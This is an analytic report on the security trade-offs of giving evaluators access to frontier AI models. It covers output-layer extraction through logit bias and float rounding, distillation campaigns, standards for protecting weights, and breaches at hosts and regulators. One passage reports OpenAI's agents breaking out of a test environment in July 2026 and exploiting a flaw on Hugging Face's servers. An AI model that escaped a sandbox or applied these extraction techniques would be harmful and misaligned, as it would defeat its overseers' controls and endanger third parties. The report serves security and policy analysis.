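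Commercial services don't show customers every score. In early 2024, OpenAI's service showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. People use this setting, called *logit bias*, to keep a model to a fixed set of answers, for example. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features over a very large number of requests to work out the complete lists of scores.

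With OpenAI's permission, researchers recovered the output matrices of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. Finding the vector length of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full matrices of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI confirmed that the lengths were right. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive, so these prices no longer apply.

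The output matrix is also a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion weights. Nobody can run a model with this matrix alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, although the vector's length gives a competitor a hint about the model's overall size.

The other layers are much harder to recover because models have *non-linear* steps between them. If the toy model replaced every negative number with zero and then passed the result through another matrix, many different inputs would give the same output, and the sums in the table would no longer work. Researchers have recovered some small, simple networks by changing the input very slightly and watching the output, but a language model's input consists of tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts.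 Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for getting past the last layer.

### What later research has added

Later work has mostly extracted more information from the same layer. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's token probabilities contain everything in its final internal vector, again up to a linear change of coordinates. An outsider can recover the vector from about as many probabilities as it has numbers. The vector reveals what the model computed for one prompt, not the model's weights. Still, an evaluator who is allowed to see a few thousand log-probabilities for each token in effect has access to one of the model's internal states too.

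*What do your logits know?* (2026) treats a model's highest scores as a middle ground between its text and its final internal vector. The two highest scores can hold slightly more information than the answer itself, and longer lists of scores can hold more.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) describes a method that doesn't need any probabilities. Earlier methods could find only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The new method relies on computers storing large numbers less precisely than small ones. Adding a suitable bias to two scores can push them past a point where the rounding becomes coarser. Which token is selected can then depend on how large the original scores were, not just on the gap between them.

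Chen and Gong needed at most 52 requests to recover a pair of scores exactly. They assume that the service always picks the highest-scoring token, lets customers set a logit bias, and gives the same scores each time for the same input. From token choices alone, they extracted a small model's 512 × 64 output matrix (32,768 numbers). This matrix is only the last layer, and the model was far smaller than any a thief would want. Chen and Gong also found that a developer can suppress this leak by subtracting the highest score from all the scores before adding the bias.

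### The distillation campaigns

Distillation doesn't require recovering any weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach.

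Anthropic says the companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers, which is useful for training another model, and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

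In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of running a larger campaign, which generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reported the accusation for Bloomberg from a copy of the letter. Alibaba had no comment. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day.

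In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a broader accusation, naming the same four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If that is right, anyone can now download a model that got some of its ability from a closed one.

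### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the companies by matching internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, tracing some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matching others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies sometimes saw the same actors on their own services. But Anthropic describes this evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the totals.

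The agencies' advisory lists the models each company copied and the skills it wanted, but doesn't give the evidence. It includes GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, yet it dates R1 to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without a fraudulent account because OpenAI has published its weights.

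The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which quotes more of the statement. Global Times added that the advisory provided no evidence. Moonshot declined to comment, and National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI didn't immediately respond.

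Defending distillation as normal doesn't quite deny that these companies did it. The basic claim seems fairly credible, since OpenAI has made similar accusations and millions of coordinated requests would be hard to mistake for ordinary use. But the accusers have interests too. Anthropic presents the campaigns as a reason to keep tight controls on chip exports. In the June letter, it asked Congress to close chip loopholes and penalise the laboratories responsible, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

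It is much less clear how much the imitators gained. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A model can appear to match another on popular tests and still be worse at unfamiliar work. The Chinese companies also have their own base models and capable engineers, and Anthropic says that distilling at this scale takes advanced chips. Measuring the benefit would require comparing one of these models trained with and without Claude's answers, and nobody has published such a comparison.

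### What an evaluator's account would add

If customers can already copy this much, required access helps an imitator only by providing what a customer account doesn't. The most valuable addition is probably the model's raw reasoning. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, and the alleged attempts by DeepSeek and Moonshot to reconstruct Claude's reasoning suggest that the summaries weren't enough for them. Even the shallowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes the written reasoning. An intruder with an evaluator's login could then collect it directly instead of trying to reconstruct it.

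Token scores would make it much easier to recover the output matrix. For a model the size of the largest LLaMA, a customer who learns four new scores with each request needs about 8,000 requests to complete one list of scores and slightly more than 8,192 lists to recover the matrix, or about 66 million requests in total. An evaluator who receives a complete list with each request needs only about 8,200. But both recover only the last layer, so the saving matters less than it seems.

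Scores are probably more useful than answers alone for training an imitation. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model answers "Canberra", and the scores also show how likely it was to answer "Sydney". An imitation can be trained on the scores for other possible answers as well, so it may need fewer examples. An evaluator often needs only a few scores, such as those for "yes" and "no", and a developer that provides just those reveals much less about the model.

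A company that wants to copy a model's coding skills gains little from unfiltered answers, because the public assistant seldom refuses coding work. A group that wants help with weapons or cyberattacks gains more, since the public assistant would refuse many of its questions. Such a group might only use the helpful-only model while it has access. But if it collected enough answers to train its own model, it would keep part of the ability after the developer closed the account.

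Access to fine-tuning probably helps an imitator less than one might expect, because some developers already sell it to customers and the altered weights stay on the developer's machines. Its main use would be to train the model to stop refusing or to show more of its reasoning, and then collect outputs the account wasn't supposed to provide.

Access to activations and gradients poses a greater risk. An evaluator who can see each layer's inputs and outputs no longer has to work backwards through the non-linear steps and, with enough of this data, could in principle recover the layers one at a time. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that anyone who can compute a simple two-layer network's gradients can copy it almost exactly. Nobody seems to have done this with a leading language model, and it would require extracting a huge amount of data, but this access would let evaluators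 try, which customers can't do.

An evaluator may also have access to a model before customers do. The campaigns that Anthropic described copied models that were already on sale, and MiniMax could switch to Anthropic's new model only after it was released. An intruder with an evaluator's pre-release login could start copying earlier.

### An evaluation compared with a campaign

Suppose an evaluator asks each of four versions of a model 2,000 questions, ten times each, for a total of 80,000 exchanges. The evaluator also gives the model 200 practical tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and runs each task ten times, with 100 exchanges per run. That adds 200,000 exchanges, bringing the total to 280,000. These numbers are assumptions, but they are plausible for a thorough evaluation.

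| Activity | Exchanges | Compared with the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's alleged campaign | More than 150,000 | About half |
| Invented evaluation | 280,000 | Same |
| Moonshot's alleged campaign | More than 3.4 million | About 12 times |
| MiniMax's alleged campaign | More than 13 million | About 46 times |
| Alibaba's alleged campaign | 28.8 million | About 103 times |
| Recovering the output matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo as a customer (estimate) | Fewer than 400 million | Up to about 1,400 times |

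The number of exchanges is a crude measure, because a request aimed at the output matrix may involve only a few tokens, while a coding task can involve thousands.

The evaluation's 280,000 exchanges are far fewer than in Alibaba's alleged campaign, but more than the 150,000 in DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek found that many worth collecting, the evaluation's records, which also include the raw reasoning, could be worth stealing. But they are a poor training set for most imitators, because answers to a biology test wouldn't teach another model to write software. An intruder who can choose the prompts is a bigger concern.

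Under the invented spending cap from the Mythos example, that intruder could collect 112 million tokens in two weeks, compared with the billions the US agencies describe. 112 million is probably too few to imitate a whole frontier model, but it might be enough to imitate one narrow skill.

The intruder might also be hard to notice. The hypothetical evaluation makes 14,000 exchanges a day over 20 business days. Each day's exchanges are about 20 times what the average fraudulent account in Anthropic's February figures made in total. A few thousand extra requests that would stand out in most customers' accounts would not be noticeable in this one.

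### Why limits also restrain auditing

Allowing evaluators fewer requests would limit copying, but evaluators, like imitators, need many requests to learn how a model behaves. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can make 30,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 10%. The lower limit would reduce the number of responses an intruder could copy by 97%, but it would also make the evaluation nearly useless for finding rare failures.

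A limit on requests hurts evaluators more than imitators when customers can get the same outputs. An imitator who wants ordinary answers can open thousands of customer accounts, as the Chinese companies allegedly did, while an evaluator who needs the unfiltered model has only one account. Limiting the outputs that only evaluators receive, such as full lists of scores, therefore makes more sense than limiting all requests equally. That doesn't solve the problem for raw reasoning, which evaluators may need to read in quantity to find out whether a model is hiding something.

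Enforcing limits also requires the developer to keep records. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of requests that use logit bias on any one prompt. An attacker can spread requests over many accounts, so the developer would have to keep a record of every customer's requests and pool them, which they warn creates significant privacy risks. Keeping these records would be especially awkward with evaluators, because the EU's rules can stop a developer from recording their activity.

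Automatic defences against distillation could unintentionally interfere with an audit, because an automated evaluation can look just like distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the warning signs in the agencies' advisory include round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and single subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company.

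The agencies suggest that developers give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. If a developer did this to an evaluator by mistake, the evaluator would be testing the wrong model and might report that a dangerous ability was absent. The developer can exempt evaluators' accounts from these defences, but it then has to know which accounts are theirs, so nobody can test the model without the developer knowing. An intruder who takes over an exempt account can also distil the model without triggering the defences.

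## How developers, evaluators and governments compare as keepers of a model

The developer holds a model's weights whether or not the law requires it to give outsiders access. Its security therefore determines the baseline risk of theft or leaks, and how much difference it makes if another organization holds the weights too.

### How well a developer can protect weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of the study by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups them into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, using compromised credentials, tampering with the supply chain, breaking into buildings, and recruiting or coercing employees.

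Nevo and colleagues also estimated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defined a security level for each class.

| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
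| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state's hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, so they wouldn't have counted on any AI company to keep its weights from one of the strongest states if that state badly wanted them. They thought reaching SL5 would probably take help from national security agencies. These are expert judgements, because nobody has good data on how often states' attempts to steal weights succeed. Dan Lahav, a co-author, also runs the evaluation and security company Irregular (Irregular, *Securing AI Model Weights*), so he has some interest in developers taking theft seriously.

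The study's most urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. Sending the weights to a ministry goes against both, because it adds another system and more people with access. Giving evaluators access through an interface fits the advice better, although the study also tells developers to harden their interfaces against theft.

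The levels help show which attackers would benefit from an extra copy. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals have a 1% chance of stealing a model from its developer in a given year and a 10% chance of stealing it from a less secure recipient, while a top state has a 90% chance of stealing it from either. If these chances are independent, the second copy raises the criminals' overall chance from 1% to about 11%, and the state's from 90% to 99%. Giving a copy to a recipient with weaker security than the developer mostly helps the attackers whom the developer could have stopped. Giving one to a recipient at least as secure as the developer is much easier to justify.

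### What developers have said and what has gone wrong

When Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for some kinds of access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It said it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, although Anthropic didn't publish an independent assessment.

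Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND's security levels for models with particular abilities, but that doesn't show the company has reached them. Outsiders mostly have to take developers' word for their security, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check it.

Known incidents at the leading developers have mostly exposed things other than weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023. The company told its staff but not the public, which learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article on the investor news site Value the Markets, describes two later accidents, neither of which involved an outside evaluator. Anthropic exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours, and OpenAI briefly let some customers of its coding product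 select unreleased models.

There is still no well-known, confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, though a state that had stolen them would keep quiet. The incentive to steal has grown since December 2023, when Nevo told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking suggests he was about right.

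### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, stole confidential information about how the company builds and runs its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he uploaded files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the later indictment put the number at more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, a networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and the listed secrets don't include model weights.

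Ding had meanwhile become involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identification card to make it look as if he was at the office.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the espionage counts in August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

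On 1 September the same judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, dates the sanctions to October.

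The case is good evidence that an employee with ordinary access can take valuable AI secrets over many months. It is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, partly because documents are much smaller. If a developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days, while copying out a thousand one-megabyte documents takes about 17 minutes. But the limit protects only the copies stored behind it, so a recipient that keeps the model on an ordinary server wouldn't have the same protection.

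Casper and colleagues argue that employees spread know-how more readily than auditors do, and Ding's case is an extreme example. An evaluator who tests a model through an interface would never have seen most of what he took. The US Senate bill, however, would let the Department of Energy ask for the code and training data along with the weights.

### A commercial host

Many developers rent machines from cloud companies, so they already depend on other organisations' security. A recent breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, reached some of its customers' weights. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

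On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached keys and other secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account of the company's two bulletins.

A month later, Fireworks corrected this in a statement of 9 November. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the statement as saying that the intrusions had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. David specifies that the attackers reached incomplete model weights. Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion on 24 October. Attackers had used a breach at a cloud provider to reach the Fireworks research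 machines hosted there and run an unauthorised program.

It is unclear which intrusion reached the weights, though UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, links the partly built models to the first. It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. A file missing some of its layers would probably be useless, but a version saved near the end of training might work almost as well as the finished model.

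Fireworks sells access to open models, so many of its customers' own models are probably adaptations of models that anyone can download. The theft of one of those would matter much less to the public than the theft of a leading closed model. Fireworks attributes the breach to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, so the intruders may not have wanted the weights. The breach is still fairly direct evidence that a copy on a commercial host's machines is exposed to attacks on the host and its suppliers.

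The change in Fireworks' account is also a reason to be cautious about early assurances. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to models, but within about five weeks of the discovery it reported that models had been accessed. Anthropic gave a similar early assurance when it said it had no evidence that the Mythos intrusion had spread beyond a supplier's environment.

Customers also had to wait for Fireworks to tell them what they had lost. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks notified Notion, which makes workplace software, on 2 November, nearly four weeks after discovering the first intrusion. The data seemed at first to be artificial test material. On 4 November Notion deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks, and two days later it learned that the intruders might have real customer data. A developer whose evaluator had lost a copy of the model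 could face the same delay unless their contract required prompt notice.

The breach also harmed other customers because Fireworks had access to their data. Uber told regulators that the intruder had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data, and its alerts never went off. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to some stored records. The records contained other credentials, and the intruder eventually used a stolen one to distribute tampered software to some of Cursor's users. This supports the warning from Hurel and colleagues that seemingly low-risk access can help with a more serious attack.

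Security researchers had found similar weaknesses before criminals were known to have used them. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that researchers from the security company Wiz got into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, which host AI models, and could reach other customers' private models and data. The companies fixed the flaws, but the researchers doubted that the usual barriers between customers on shared machines were strong enough.

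### Evaluators

Evaluators could be safer than developers in some ways. A briber would have fewer people to approach in a team of ten than in a company of several thousand, and an evaluator needs access to a particular model for only a short time. But a small organisation can rarely afford a large security team.

There is little public evidence to settle this. None of the best-known evaluators seems to have published an independent assessment of its defences against RAND's security levels. They may have good reasons to keep the details private, since a list of defences would also help attackers, but they could publish the overall result. For now, a developer or regulator can learn more by asking an evaluator about its security than the public can from published sources.

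General security certificates are only partly useful. For example, a *SOC 2* report is an outside auditor's opinion on a company's controls. It may show that an evaluator removes old accounts and trains its staff, but it doesn't establish that the evaluator could protect a frontier model from a criminal syndicate. David similarly argues that customers should ask what a supplier holds and what else it can access, because they can't learn this from a SOC 2 report or a promise not to retain data.

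The same questions apply to an evaluator's suppliers. Braintrust sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI models, and its customers store model keys with it. In May 2026, Braintrust asked all its customers to replace their keys after somebody compromised one of its accounts, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. Braintrust had found only one affected customer. But if an evaluator had stored a key to a helpful-only model there, that model's security would have depended partly on a company the developer might never have heard of.

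Tests can also go wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, got into Hugging Face's servers and exploited a flaw in code that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with public models. The incident is evidence that a leading developer's test environment was weak, but not that anyone stole a restricted model's weights.

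That incident suggests that anyone who tests a model's hacking ability needs a well-isolated environment. An outside evaluator must either rely on the developer to isolate the environment well or have the skill to do it itself. The incident happened during a developer's own evaluation, so it doesn't show that outsiders run worse tests.

### Government bodies

The two government institutes that test most frontier models belong to larger bodies with general security rules. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American centre is part of NIST, the standards agency that writes many of the security controls other US agencies must follow. Neither seems to have published a standard specifically for holding frontier model weights.

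Governments' general security record is mixed at best. The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government computer systems, and that one in three government cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the EU's institutions, as a group, hadn't prepared well enough for the threats they faced. The EU has since adopted common security rules for its institutions. These reports cover many offices and old systems, so they are only a rough guide to how well the AI Office would protect a model.

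Regulators have also lost information that companies had to give them. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' results before publication. Traders used the stolen results to make at least $4.1 million. Better security at the companies wouldn't have prevented the theft.

A more recent breach involved bank examiners, whose work is closer to evaluating a model. Intruders spent more than a year reading emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. In April 2025 the agency acknowledged that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Some large banks reportedly stopped sending the agency certain information electronically for a time. A breach at a regulator can therefore weaken its oversight by making companies more reluctant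 to cooperate.

In the closest American example, OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install the weights of one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories. The weights are not known to have leaked from there. The arrangement was voluntary and served the laboratory's own research, but it suggests that a developer may be willing to trust some government sites with a closed model.

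The Senate bill names the department but does not specify a laboratory or type of network. The department runs both isolated classified computers and ordinary office systems, and a copy of a model would probably be safer in an isolated laboratory than on an office network. In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into some systems at the department's nuclear security agency. The department said that the effect was small, and there was no public sign that the hackers had reached classified information.

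Governments have an advantage over private evaluators because they can give employees security clearances, prosecute them for disclosing secrets and call on intelligence agencies for help, which Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need to defend against the strongest states. But those agencies have lost some of their own most dangerous secrets.

In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Criminals and states soon reused one of the tools, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The tool helped spread WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, and NotPetya, a Russian attack that June that did about $10 billion of damage by an official American estimate.

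The CIA also lost hacking tools when one of its software engineers, Joshua Schulte, passed a large collection to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in March 2017. Although the agency had strong reasons to protect such tools, an internal review later found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that controls on removable storage were poor.

These losses are strong evidence that secrecy laws and expert staff don't guarantee that a government can keep a valuable file secure. They aren't evidence that governments are worse at this than AI companies, because foreign intelligence services have spent decades attacking the NSA and CIA, probably with far more effort than they have spent on most AI companies. The agencies had also made or bought these tools for their own use, and nobody had been required to hand them over.

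Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw about a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool and two months before WannaCry, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A single patch would do much less to limit the damage from a leaked model, which could help attackers find many different flaws.

### Access that the law builds in

Opponents of required access often point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group that broke into several American telephone companies. A 1994 law requires these companies to be able to tap calls when a court orders it. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the group had copied some information connected with court-ordered requests, taken customers' call records, and compromised the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

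The law had required companies to build systems that could expose private calls, which made those systems valuable to spies as well as the police. A foreign government that learns whose phones the FBI is tapping may also learn which of its own agents are under suspicion. A regulator's account at an AI developer is comparable in one respect, since it could also attract spies, both for the model and for the regulator's findings.

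But public accounts suggest that Salt Typhoon mainly got in with stolen logins and through unpatched network equipment, and reached the wiretap systems afterwards. The wiretap law gave the intruders more to take, but it doesn't seem to have helped them get in. They would have obtained many call records even without the law, because telephone companies keep those for their own purposes.

An older case supports the objection better. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. They did it by secretly switching on an interception function that the equipment's maker had built in for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone hadn't installed the companion system that records such taps. The missing record is a good reason to worry about the Commission's power to have a developer's logging disabled.

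Wiretap systems exist permanently at every large telephone company and can reach almost any customer, whereas a single developer can open an account for an evaluator and close it after a month. A permanent interface that regulators could use at any time would be much more like a wiretap system.

The American wiretap law also shows the risk of leaving security requirements vague. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon hacks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law obliged telephone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November. More than 30 years after Congress required companies to provide wiretap access, regulators still disagreed about whether the same law required them to protect it.

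### A partner with a copy

In February 2004, part of the source code for Windows NT and Windows 2000 appeared on the internet. Clues in the files pointed to Mainsoft, a software company that had licensed the code from Microsoft to help Windows programs run on other systems. Microsoft said nobody had broken into its own network.

This case is close to what the objection to copies describes. Microsoft's own defences seem to have held, and the code leaked from Mainsoft, a partner that had a legitimate use for it. Mainsoft had been a partner for about ten years, far longer than an evaluator would need a model. Within days of the leak, somebody who had studied the code reported a flaw in an old version of Internet Explorer.

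A leak of model weights would have worse consequences. The leaked code was only part of Windows, and even the complete code would have taken skill to turn into a working product, whereas a complete weights file runs immediately on suitable hardware. But Microsoft chose Mainsoft as a commercial partner for business reasons. The leak is evidence about how such partners look after copies, and it doesn't show that a legally required examiner would do worse.

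Microsoft also said in 2004 that the leak was unrelated to the programme through which it let governments inspect its code. So at least in that incident, the code leaked from a business partner rather than a government examiner.

### Inspections with better records

Microsoft began its Government Security Program in 2003 because governments wanted to check Windows for hidden weaknesses. From 2014 it opened centres where officials could examine source code on its premises. There is no well-known leak from these centres, but in 2017 Microsoft confirmed that some code it had shared more widely, with computer makers and other partners, had appeared on a hobbyists' website. This fits the view that controlled examination is safer than distributing copies, although the government examiners may also have been fewer and more careful than the partners.

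Britain's examination of Huawei's equipment is a stricter test of whether outsiders can find serious problems this way. The Chinese company paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where, from 2010, British staff with security clearances examined the software in its telephone equipment. An oversight board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the work, and in 2019 it reported serious defects in how Huawei built its software, so the arrangement didn't stop the examiners from criticising Huawei. There is no well-known leak of Huawei's code from the centre.

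But the examiners had trouble confirming that the code they had studied matched the software running in British networks. Evaluators face the same problem if they test a model on a developer's premises and the public gets a different version. Testing a model also differs from reading code because a helpful-only model's answers may be dangerous in themselves, while telephone software is mainly useful to someone already planning an attack.

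International weapons inspectors work under more hostile conditions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under a treaty that lets companies shield unrelated secrets, a practice called *managed access*. For example, a company can cover a control panel if the inspectors can still establish that the plant isn't making weapons. An AI developer could similarly withhold details of a model's design that are irrelevant to a test, but an evaluator may not know beforehand which details matter.

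Spies also target inspectors. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, and expelled four of them. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. An AI regulator investigating a dangerous model could expect similar attention even if it held no weights, because its findings would be worth stealing.

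The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civil nuclear plants for decades, and there is no well-known case of its inspectors helping anyone steal nuclear material. They measure the material, fit seals and review camera recordings while the plant's operator keeps the uranium. This record is encouraging for access that leaves a model with its developer, but much less relevant to sending out copies. The IAEA can discover missing uranium by comparing the stock with the operator's accounts, but counting a ministry's copies of a model's weights wouldn't reveal a theft, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place.

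## Ways to give access without handing over a copy

A developer can let outsiders examine a model closely while keeping the weights file. The Google-supported taskforce report that Hurel and colleagues published for RUSI in May 2026 is a guide to doing this securely. It covers only private evaluators and independent researchers who examine closed models, so its findings apply only loosely to the EU's AI Office or the US Department of Energy.

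### Which access carries which risk

Hurel and colleagues rate how useful eight kinds of access would be to an attacker for each of eight risks. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. A high rating doesn't mean that an attack is likely. They expect to revise the ratings. The table gives their ratings for four of the risks.

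| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals, including weights | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Settings and hidden instructions | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Medium |
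| Training data | Not rated | Low | High | Not rated |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Connected tools and keys | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | High |
| The machines that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The matrix has a single row for reading internals, so an evaluator who sees a few activations through an interface gets the same "high" rating for theft as one who receives the whole weights file. It is therefore a poor guide to how much safer an interface is than a copy.

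Hurel and colleagues also list controls for each risk. To prevent theft, they suggest keeping weights in protected hardware, blocking exports from the evaluator's working environment, reviewing records of each session, screening the evaluator's staff and requiring the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards. To guard against stolen credentials, they suggest physical security keys and accounts that give access only to what the work requires. Contracts would require evaluators to report breaches and forbid them from collecting outputs the way someone distilling the model would.

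Most of these measures are standard in cybersecurity and seem sensible. But Hurel and colleagues don't estimate how much each one reduces the risk or what it costs, and they call for evidence on how well the controls work.

### A research interface

Bucknall and Trager proposed in 2023 that developers build a "research API", an interface with more functions than paying customers get. They reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what it should offer. They recommended token scores, more control over how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning, details of the model's training, continued access to old versions, and sets of related models that differ in only one way, such as size.

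Their recommended interface doesn't let researchers look at or change the model's internals, because these are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. But they also describe a deeper kind of access, in which a researcher runs a calculation on the internals without necessarily seeing the numbers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell that somebody is testing it. The work could go like this:

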